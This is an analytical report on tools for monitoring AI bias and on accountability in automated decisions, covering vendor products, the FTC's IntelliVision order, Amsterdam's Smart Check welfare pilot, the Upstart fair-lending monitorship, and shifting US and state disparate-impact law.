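Two of the largest cloud companies are withdrawing features that resemble IBM's. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in *Clarify availability change* that it would close SageMaker Clarify, which calculates bias measures and SHAP values, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Classmethod (2026), a cloud consultancy, lists the same date for Amazon's Model Monitor, which detects drift, and for A2I, which sends uncertain predictions to human reviewers. Existing customers can keep using Clarify and Model Monitor, but AWS plans no new features for either. Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down a year later. Google suggests customers use the free versions of SHAP and LIME instead.

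AWS's reason is that customers can reproduce Clarify's bias measures, which it calls "standardized arithmetic", with ordinary data software, and that Clarify already used the free SHAP library for its explanations. AWS is right that the measures are easy to reproduce, since an adverse impact ratio takes one division. Customers who paid for Clarify still had to do the difficult parts of bias testing, which are getting data on groups, choosing a measure and acting on the result. AWS also offers a service for evaluating language models, but says it does not replace bias detection for models that use tables of data.

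AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* gives customers free sample code to adapt. By default, one sample raises an alert when more than 30 percent of a model's inputs have drifted, and another when more than 5 percent have, which shows how arbitrary a threshold can be. For a model with 20 inputs, the first would raise an alert once seven inputs had drifted and the second once two had. AWS expects customers to set their own limits for drift and for gaps between groups.

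IBM still sells Watson OpenScale, separately or as part of watsonx.governance, a larger package that adds records of each model's history and tools for managing risk. DataRobot and Databricks still document fairness monitoring. In mid-2025, Microsoft's Azure platform had a Responsible AI dashboard that combined fairness assessment with other tools and could export a scorecard for compliance staff.

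Independent monitoring firms sell software that works across several cloud platforms, but larger companies have begun to buy them. Cisco bought Galileo, which evaluates AI agents, in April 2026, according to TechTarget. In August, the software company Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize for $915 million. According to MSSP Alert, Arize detects hallucinations (false statements by language models), measures the quality of outputs and traces how AI systems behave.

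Lending specialists do a narrower job in more depth. They can infer race from applicants' names and addresses, calculate the ratios that US regulators look at, and train many candidate models to search for a less discriminatory alternative. A general monitor like OpenScale is designed to find a gap in the current model, so a lender that needs a better model may get more from a specialist. A specialist that sells a lender its credit model and then tests that model for bias has a conflict of interest.

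Human-led audits can cover the parts of a decision system that software does not log. An auditor can interview loan officers, compare refusal letters with the model's actual reasons and ask why the lender uses postcode at all. In the diversity visa lottery, monitoring software might have flagged the odd pattern among the winners, but it took an inspector to find out that the contractor had tested its own program. Audits are slower, though, and their findings can become outdated as soon as conditions change. A lender can therefore sensibly use monitoring software to find changes between audits and an auditor to judge what they mean. The lender usually pays for either service and may be able to keep the results private.

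### From models to agents

The remaining vendors increasingly sell monitoring for language models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software). IBM (2025) extended watsonx.governance to agents in June 2025, with measures such as answer relevance, context relevance and faithfulness. Faithfulness here measures whether an answer agrees with the documents the agent was given, not whether a stated reason is the real one. An agent that screens CVs could score well on all three while accepting fewer applicants with certain names, so an employer would still need to compare acceptance rates between groups.

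A year later, Ashoori and Byrd (2026), in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, presented watsonx.governance mainly as a tool for governance, risk and compliance. Its planned features included software that monitors for new regulations and a central inventory of a company's AI systems. In October, IBM (2026) announced a product that records who owns each agent and what authority it has, gives it short-lived credentials and can revoke its access if it attempts something unauthorised.

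These records help with the problem of "many hands", because a forum can start from the register of owners. But IBM also calls the agents themselves "accountable". Livingston and Ashoori (2026), in *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*, explain this as measuring agents against business outcomes and governing them from the start. Under Bovens's definition, that is only a company supervising its own tools, with no forum to answer to. An agent might meet every business target by turning away people with a good claim to the service.

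### The IntelliVision case

Vendors can get into legal trouble for overstating what their products do. IntelliVision sells facial recognition software used in home security systems. It advertised that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, was trained on millions of faces and performed with "zero gender or racial bias". On 3 December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against the company and a proposed settlement.

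The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and then created variants of those images. *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) includes a statement by Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner. He cites the complaint's allegations that the software was not among the hundred best algorithms the US standards agency had tested and that its error rates differed substantially by race and sex.

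The commission approved the final order 5–0 on 13 January 2025, according to the law firm Hunton. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order did not require it to pay anything. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which lasts 20 years, bars the company from misrepresenting the accuracy of its facial recognition or how the technology performs for different groups. The company may claim that the technology is accurate or unbiased only if it has competent and reliable testing to support the claim when it makes it. Qualified people must do the testing objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept. The company must record the dates, methods and results of the tests, the number and sources of the images and people used, and anything that contradicts the results. At the time of the settlement, each violation could cost up to $51,744.

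Ferguson's statement is the most useful part of the case for other vendors. Because IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without defining it, he thought the company had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation of the word. One such interpretation was that an unbiased system has equal error rates, which the software did not have. Ferguson himself did not accept that an unbiased system must have them, and he regarded the meaning of "bias" as open to philosophical and political dispute.

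A company that sold credit models would find that standard even harder to meet, because equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict when groups repay at different rates. If a reasonable customer could take "bias-free" to mean any of the three, the claim would be false on at least one reading. The company could avoid this by stating which measure it used, for which groups and on what data. IBM's current page for OpenScale promises outcomes "free from harmful bias and drift", and a customer could reasonably ask for the same details. (The order binds only IntelliVision, and Ferguson's reasoning is one commissioner's view.)

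The FTC has since become less willing to restrict AI companies. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, saying that the complaint was legally inadequate and the order burdened innovation. It objected to condemning a product because someone might misuse it. That objection doesn't apply to IntelliVision, whose offence was its own advertising. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, listed the IntelliVision order as in force in mid-2026.

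### Turning claims into tests

A buyer can ask for a test of each promise before signing a contract. To test bias detection, for example, a lender could take a copy of its past decisions and alter some of them so that the approval rates are 65 percent for one group and 45 percent for another. The monitor should raise an alert within an agreed number of records. The lender should then run it on a copy with equal approval rates and count the false alarms. Similar tests are possible for other common claims:

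| Claim | What would show it | What the service cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| It explains each decision | Repeated runs give a refused applicant the same main reasons, and changing those inputs changes the output as the explanation implies | That the reasons justify a refusal |
| It detects bias in use | It finds gaps that the buyer has planted and rarely raises an alert when there are none | That a gap is unlawful, or that the buyer chose the right measure |
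| It corrects bias | Approval and error rates for each group, before and after, on applicants who came later | That the correction is legal, or fair to the individuals whose results changed |
| It records accuracy and lineage | The buyer can reconstruct a year-old decision from the stored inputs, model version and cut-off | How accurate the model would have been for people the lender refused |
| It keeps a model robust | A stated property stays within stated limits under a stated change, such as data from the last recession | How the model will respond to changes that nobody tested |
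| The model is free of bias | Results on a named measure, for named groups, with the size and source of the sample | That the model is fair on every other measure |
| It makes AI agents accountable | For any action, the records identify the agent's owner and who authorised it | That the owner has to answer to anyone outside the company |

The lender should also ask who may see the results. A vendor's contract might treat test reports as confidential, or let the vendor delete the logs when the subscription ends. If a court asked about a refusal two years later, a lender that had agreed to such terms could have no evidence to show, even if its system had passed every test in the table.

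## Two deployed systems under outside scrutiny: Amsterdam and Upstart

Outsiders seldom get to test a working decision system, because the records are private and the deployer can usually keep the results to itself. Two exceptions are Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation, and the credit model of Upstart, a US online lending platform. Amsterdam gave journalists the model and ran their tests on the city's records. Upstart let a civil rights law firm examine its model after two advocacy groups raised concerns about discrimination.

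### Why Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article came from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

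Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. It also wanted to avoid a repeat of the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the government used an algorithm to look for fraud and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

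The team chose an explainable boosting machine, which is essentially an additive model of the kind Rudin recommends. Its 15 inputs included past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcode. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who checked whether it deserved investigation. A second officer then investigated and a third employee made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

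The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in this data. The city admitted that its staff had used some subjective judgement when labelling cases "investigation-worthy", so the model could learn their prejudices. More than half of the training cases also had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice.

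### Which errors to equalise

Lighthouse Reports compared the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those who did not warrant investigation, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those flagged, share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

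The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations do harm and that groups should bear that harm equally. It rejected the fourth as mainly about efficiency.

The city's measure has a drawback, because it is the number of wrongful flags as a share of all applicants, including those who did warrant investigation. The figures in the table imply that 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the others did not warrant it. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 percent of each group, the city would have considered it fair, but applicants who didn't warrant investigation would have had a 26 percent chance of being flagged if they were Dutch and a 35 percent chance if they weren't.

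The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite tendency, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

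The team then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. This almost eliminated that gap, but the team did not try to correct any others. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, as did the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is an overstatement. An imperfect model can't satisfy every fairness measure when base rates differ, but a more accurate one could still narrow several gaps at once.

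### The reviewers and the welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. In internal tests, the model appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot had produced any results, the city told residents in the register that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected cases better than staff did.

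In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. According to the city-hosted site openresearch.amsterdam, members objected that using year of birth as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. The team removed age and some other inputs, but in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop altogether. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The 3 percent figure is plausible, since caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of people and fewer than half of investigations found wrongdoing. The council's advice was not binding, and the city went ahead.

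Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who reviewed the city's AI systems, warned instead that reweighting by nationality could reduce bias against migrants as a whole while leaving the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Such bias is harder to detect in smaller groups.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and the share of flagged cases that warranted investigation barely changed. The gaps found in the first test had reversed, so that women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

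Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low. If more than half of the cases a model learned from warranted investigation, it will tend to flag too many people in a group where far fewer do. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The city's own summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is more convincing because it draws on detailed counts that the city supplied, whereas the summary gives no figures. However, both comparisons with caseworkers may be unreliable. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check during the pilot, so the city could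 not compare the two on the same applications, but the Pulitzer Center article describes people reviewing those applications too.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the evidence on bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the rates were 20 percent and 24.4 percent, the same ratio, it would arise by chance only about one time in 30. A 22 percent difference is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying rates and a significance test.

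In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate, and the team could not show that it met this requirement. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

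### Did the safeguards work?

One reading is that Amsterdam's safeguards worked. The city set a condition, measured whether the model met it, and stopped after fewer than 1,600 applications. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

But the model had passed every earlier review, and the city discovered that it wasn't ready only through a pilot that exposed real applicants to its mistakes. The city could have taken the safer option of repeating its first test on new applications, with experts checking the reweighted model's choices and no consequences for applicants. That might have revealed the reversal before any applicant was investigated because of it.

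The other reading is that the city should never have begun the pilot. The Participation Council objected to scoring every applicant in order to find a few, an objection that would apply even if the pilot had gone perfectly. De Zwart also questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. The pilot's failure confirms his warning about hidden biases, but it can't settle whether this kind of scoring is legitimate.

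Ending the project also sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to them was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, replies that the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. Her position is consistent, since she can oppose the model without defending the caseworkers.

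The safeguards limited the harm, but most of them addressed how to build the model rather than whether to build it. Elected councillors, who could have debated that question, learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

### How Upstart came to have a monitor

Upstart's model predicts whether applicants will default or repay early, using their credit records and less common information, such as where they studied. Software converts the predictions into an interest rate, and Upstart declines anyone whose rate is above its partner lenders' maximum.

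In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, and several senators wrote to the company. Upstart then stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and began grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. For example, if graduates of such a college earn 10 percent more than the average for minority-serving colleges, the model treats the college as 10 percent above the average for all colleges.

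That December, Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and a civil rights organisation agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) contains the terms:

- Upstart pays the monitor up to $1.75 million, whatever it concludes.
- Upstart gives the monitor the data it needs and adopts its recommendations within a commercially reasonable time.
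- The two groups promise not to sue Upstart under fair-lending law while the agreement lasts. If Upstart refuses a recommendation and does not give way within 30 days of a warning, they may end the agreement and sue.
- Nobody may go to court to enforce the agreement, except to protect confidential information.
- The monitor has the final say over its reports, but the public versions must leave out the specific results of its tests.

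### What the monitor could see and what it found

The monitor and its statisticians experimented on a replica of Upstart's model, then checked promising alternatives in Upstart's systems. They relied on Upstart's BISG estimates of race and examined only people who met the basic requirements of at least one partner lender. They did not study marketing, so their tests would not have shown whether Upstart's advertising failed to reach Black borrowers.

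Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) found that Upstart approved Black applicants less often than white applicants, with an adverse impact ratio below 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. The monitor used 0.90 as its threshold instead of the usual 0.80 because developers can build and test alternatives to an automated model fairly easily. The ratios are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether the figure for Black applicants was 0.89 or 0.60. According to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called such gaps an industry-wide challenge.

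The monitor also looked for proxies, meaning inputs that are useful to the model mainly because they reveal a protected trait. It found no evidence that any single input was a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but warned that its method could not detect proxies that the model creates by combining inputs.

Upstart later described these findings too favorably. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024), a joint statement, an Upstart executive claimed that the monitor had "confirmed our model does not lead to pricing disparities". The monitor had found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, though the differences were below its threshold for further review.

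### Two alternative models

Because of the gap in approvals, the monitor searched for a less discriminatory alternative. It tried many combinations of inputs and settings, and Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of the resulting models. Accuracy is how well a model predicts the cash a loan will bring in, and a higher error score means lower accuracy.

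| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so both models would have increased its revenue, while the lenders and investors who fund the loans would have taken the direct loss. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts borrowers' behaviour correctly. The monitor found signs that this model overestimated defaults, so the true cost could be lower.

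The monitor preferred Model 2, which was as good as Upstart's model at identifying borrowers who would default. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended that the company use the same method on future versions.

### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) records that Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its rule for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough. Upstart now tests for disparate impact before every update and searches for alternatives whenever a group's ratio is below 0.90.

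A model's measured error depends partly on which loans developers use to test it. The monitor estimated that the average error of Upstart's model had a standard error of 10 points, so a similar test had a 68 percent chance of giving a result within 10 points of the first. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty by deploying the model, so an alternative whose average error fell within the same range should also be acceptable. This standard would allow Model 2 but not Model 4.

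Upstart instead compares two models directly on the same sets of loans. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose Upstart's model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points on five sets of loans, and an alternative does 5 points worse on each. A direct comparison shows that the alternative did worse on all five sets. The monitor's method would not detect this difference, because the first model's average is 500 with a standard error of about 7, which puts the alternative's average of 505 well within the monitor's range.

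Upstart's method is better for establishing whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor's range reflects how noisy the test is, and accepting that unavoidable uncertainty doesn't commit a lender to accepting a predictable loss as well. The range also depends on the testing procedure. The monitor calculated that using 15 or more sets of loans, as Upstart does, would shrink the range to about 5 points, barely enough to include Model 2.

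But the legal question is whether an alternative can reasonably serve the same business need, and a real loss in performance may be too small to prevent that. To test this, the monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets of the later loans. This suggests that the loss may be too small to matter on newer loans, although the monitor chose the alternative's inputs using data that included the later loans, which may have improved its results.

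The monitor's strongest argument is that a lender following Upstart's rule, which tolerates no loss in performance, would rarely adopt an alternative model, and its search for one could become "window-dressing". Developers tune a lender's model to score as well as possible on one measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse on it. Estimated profit would be a better basis for a limit than either side's statistical test, because a court could ask directly whether a 3.6 percent loss to investors defeats a legitimate business need.

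Upstart argued that it depends on outside investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. It said its own approach could also reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart had developed a new method based on adversarial training, which it planned to use to reduce disparate impact only when a ratio fell below 0.80. It also proposed a programme of lower interest rates for disadvantaged applicants, which the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse or help design. The monitoring ended in March 2024 without agreement.

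### A public forum and a private one

| | Amsterdam | Upstart |
|---|---|---|
| Who could ask questions | The city council, the Participation Council, outside advisers and journalists | The monitor, the two advocacy groups and a federal regulator |
| Who could see the data | City staff saw individual records; journalists saw the model and totals for each group | The monitor saw individual records; the advocacy groups saw confidential reports |
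| What the public learned | The type of model, its cut-off and error counts for each group | The monitor's methods, which groups faced gaps, and some effects of the alternatives |
| Who could impose consequences | The alderman and the city council could end the project | The advocacy groups could end the agreement and sue; a regulator or court could apply the law |

The private monitor had better access than the journalists. European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. The journalists had to trust the city not to alter the numbers. They saw no sign that it had, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

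The public learned more about Amsterdam's errors than about Upstart's. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, so other researchers can check its conclusions or apply a different measure of fairness. Upstart's critics have to rely on the monitor's judgement of whether a gap was large or small.

Consequences were also easier to impose in Amsterdam. Groot Wassink had to defend the project before elected councillors, and he gave their likely criticism as a reason for stopping it. The Participation Council, which represented the people with most to lose, could question the city and give its judgement but could not stop anything. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

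Upstart could reject the monitor's main recommendation and lose little more than its critics' promise not to sue. Even if the critics sued, they would have to keep the monitor's detailed reports confidential unless a court or regulator required disclosure, which Upstart could oppose. While the agreement lasted, it also barred them from publicly disparaging Upstart's no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. In such a letter, the agency states that it does not intend to act against a company over a particular practice.

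The CFPB was a second forum, with its own legal powers. Its 2020 conditions required Upstart to report significant changes to its model in advance, test for adverse impact and research less discriminatory alternatives. But the agencies had not specified how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model, and the monitor knew of no court decision on a comparable case. In the final report, Upstart, the advocacy groups and the monitor all asked regulators to clarify what they expect.

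## What the law requires firms to explain, test and answer for

Since Upstart and its critics asked regulators for clarity in 2024, federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparities that lenders did not intend. Some states have kept or strengthened their own rules, so a firm's duties now depend heavily on where it operates and what kinds of decisions it makes.

The law can require an organisation that uses a decision system to give people reasons, test for bias, keep the system accurate and secure, and answer for harm, but few laws impose all four duties.

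| Law | Reasons | Bias tests | Accuracy and security | Answering for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Principal reasons for a refusal | No explicit duty | Very little | Applicants and regulators can sue |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Notice, explanation and human review | None | Vendors disclose known limitations; people can correct their data | The attorney general enforces it; discrimination suits rely on other laws |
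| New York City Local Law 144 (hiring) | Notice that a tool is in use | Yearly independent audit | None | City fines |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Vendors examine their data for bias | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Fines |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | How an automated decision used someone's data | No explicit duty | Accurate and secure personal data | Fines and compensation |

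US federal law bans discrimination in lending, but no federal statute requires lenders to test their models for it. Lenders test because they might otherwise lose a lawsuit or fail a regulator's examination, so a narrower legal definition of discrimination also gives them less reason to test.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons for the decision or tell her that she can ask for them. Lenders usually meet this duty with reason codes.

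In a 2022 circular, the CFPB held that lenders using machine learning have the same duty to explain their decisions as lenders using older methods. A lender could not excuse itself by saying its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not use the sample reasons printed in Regulation B when none of them was accurate. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where she shopped could not simply write "purchasing history".

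The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026 but left refusal notices alone, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers. A lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone is therefore still breaking the law, but lenders and applicants have lost the official examples of what counts as a specific enough reason.

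An applicant's options after a credit denial depend partly on where the lender got its data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of someone refused because of her rental history. If the record came from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the bureau, and she can dispute any mistake with the bureau. If the lender collected the record itself, she does not have those rights.

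ECOA requires much less on accuracy. A lender whose scoring system considers age must revalidate it periodically, but the Act does not require a model to stay accurate in a recession.

### Disparate impact leaves Regulation B

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress intended the disparate impact standard, or "effects test", to apply to credit. The CFPB's new rule, published on April 22, 2026 and effective from July 21, states that ECOA provides for no such test. A neutral criterion is now unlawful under the regulation only if a lender designed or applied it as a proxy for a protected trait, intending to help or harm people because of that trait.

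The lender in the earlier example has a model that uses only postcode and approves 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Under the old rule, a plaintiff could bring a case based on that gap, and the lender would have had to justify using postcode. The new rule requires her to prove that the lender chose postcode to favour group A. Accurate refusal letters would not help her much, because they would name postcode but not explain why the lender used it.

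The new standard may also discourage lenders from measuring the gap. If a lender measures it and keeps using the model, a plaintiff could cite the measurement as evidence of intent, even though a lender can know about a harm without intending it.

Other federal agencies have made similar changes, following a presidential order of April 2025. The FTC, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August 2026, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The agency that supervises national banks removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In November, however, the Federal Reserve warned that the rental and employment records lenders use can serve as proxies in unfair lending.

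Cooley, a law firm, advises lenders that they can still face disparate impact claims. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on homes, and state laws may cover other loans. A lender that stopped testing because of the federal rule could therefore still lose a case over a mortgage model, or over a personal loan in a state with a stricter law.

The CFPB argues mainly from ECOA's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the effects of an action as well as the actor's intent. The Fair Housing Act forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable because of race, but ECOA has no equivalent phrase. NCLC replies that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race resembles employment law, which the Court read in 1971 to include disparate impact. A Senate committee cited that decision when Congress extended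 ECOA to race, and Congress later amended the Act several times without objecting to the effects test. This history favours the CFPB's critics, although the text alone somewhat favours the CFPB. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a judge could reject either the CFPB's new interpretation or its old one.

At least two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. It also objects to the rulemaking process, including a 32-day comment period that drew more than 60,000 comments, and disputes the authority of the CFPB's acting director to issue the rule. One of the firms representing it is Relman Colfax, the former Upstart monitor. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a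 second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed in that state on October 29. NCLC is among the lawyers in the second case, so its analysis of the rule is an opponent's.

The rule also narrows two other protections. One is Regulation B's ban on discouraging people from applying because of a protected trait, which used to cover acts and practices and now covers only statements and images. Cooley notes that a lender's choice of where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement by itself. This makes it harder to challenge a lender whose online advertisements never reach Black borrowers.

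The other change restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups on terms that would otherwise be illegally discriminatory. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. A lender that finds a racial gap has therefore lost one of the few lawful ways to address it directly.

### New Jersey goes the other way

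On December 15, 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rule covers employment, housing, home lending and other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) draws its description of the rule mainly from the association's complaint of September 3, 2026.

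According to the complaint, the rule lets someone challenging a lender rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and does not require them to show that a gap is large or statistically significant. If so, this is a weakness, because small samples often produce gaps by chance. In housing and home lending, the rule also makes the business prove that it had no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. The association contends that federal law puts this burden on the challenger.

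Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, so a lender that bore the burden of proof could hardly show that no better one exists. It could only document a serious search by recording which alternatives it tried, how they performed and why it stopped. Placing the burden on lenders would therefore push them to test alternatives even if no clause ordered them to.

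The association argues that the surest way to comply would be to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. This objection is strong against group-specific cut-offs but much weaker against dropping an input that adds little accuracy, since that change applies to everyone. Choosing between finished models by the size of their racial gaps is the difficult case. The chosen model treats two applicants with identical files alike, but the lender picked it partly for its racial results. The association's claims under the equal protection guarantee and federal lending law may depend on whether that choice is lawful. No judge had ruled when Romero's article appeared in September.

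A national lender cannot easily ignore New Jersey's rule while it waits. The association says that every member lending there must now pay to check whether its underwriting, pricing and servicing have uneven results. The association presents these checks as a cost of the rule, but supporters of bias testing want lenders to run them.

### Colorado keeps explanations and drops the duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have required firms to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess the effects of their systems. The AI company xAI challenged it in federal court, and on April 27, 2026 the court stayed enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general, as the National Law Review reports. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops all three requirements, according to the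 law firm Ogletree.

The new law covers decisions on matters such as loans, jobs, housing, insurance and public benefits when an automated system materially influences them. Under the text that the Colorado General Assembly passed, a deployer must:

1. Announce that it uses the system before using it in a decision. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of a decision against someone, describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out more, including who developed the system and what kinds of personal data it used.
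3. On request, explain how to correct wrong data and offer "meaningful human review", to the extent that this is commercially reasonable.
4. Keep the records needed to show that it complied for at least three years.

Vendors must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and what limitations they know of. They must also supply the information deployers need for their notices. Neither vendors nor deployers have to reveal trade secrets, but they must disclose when they are withholding something.

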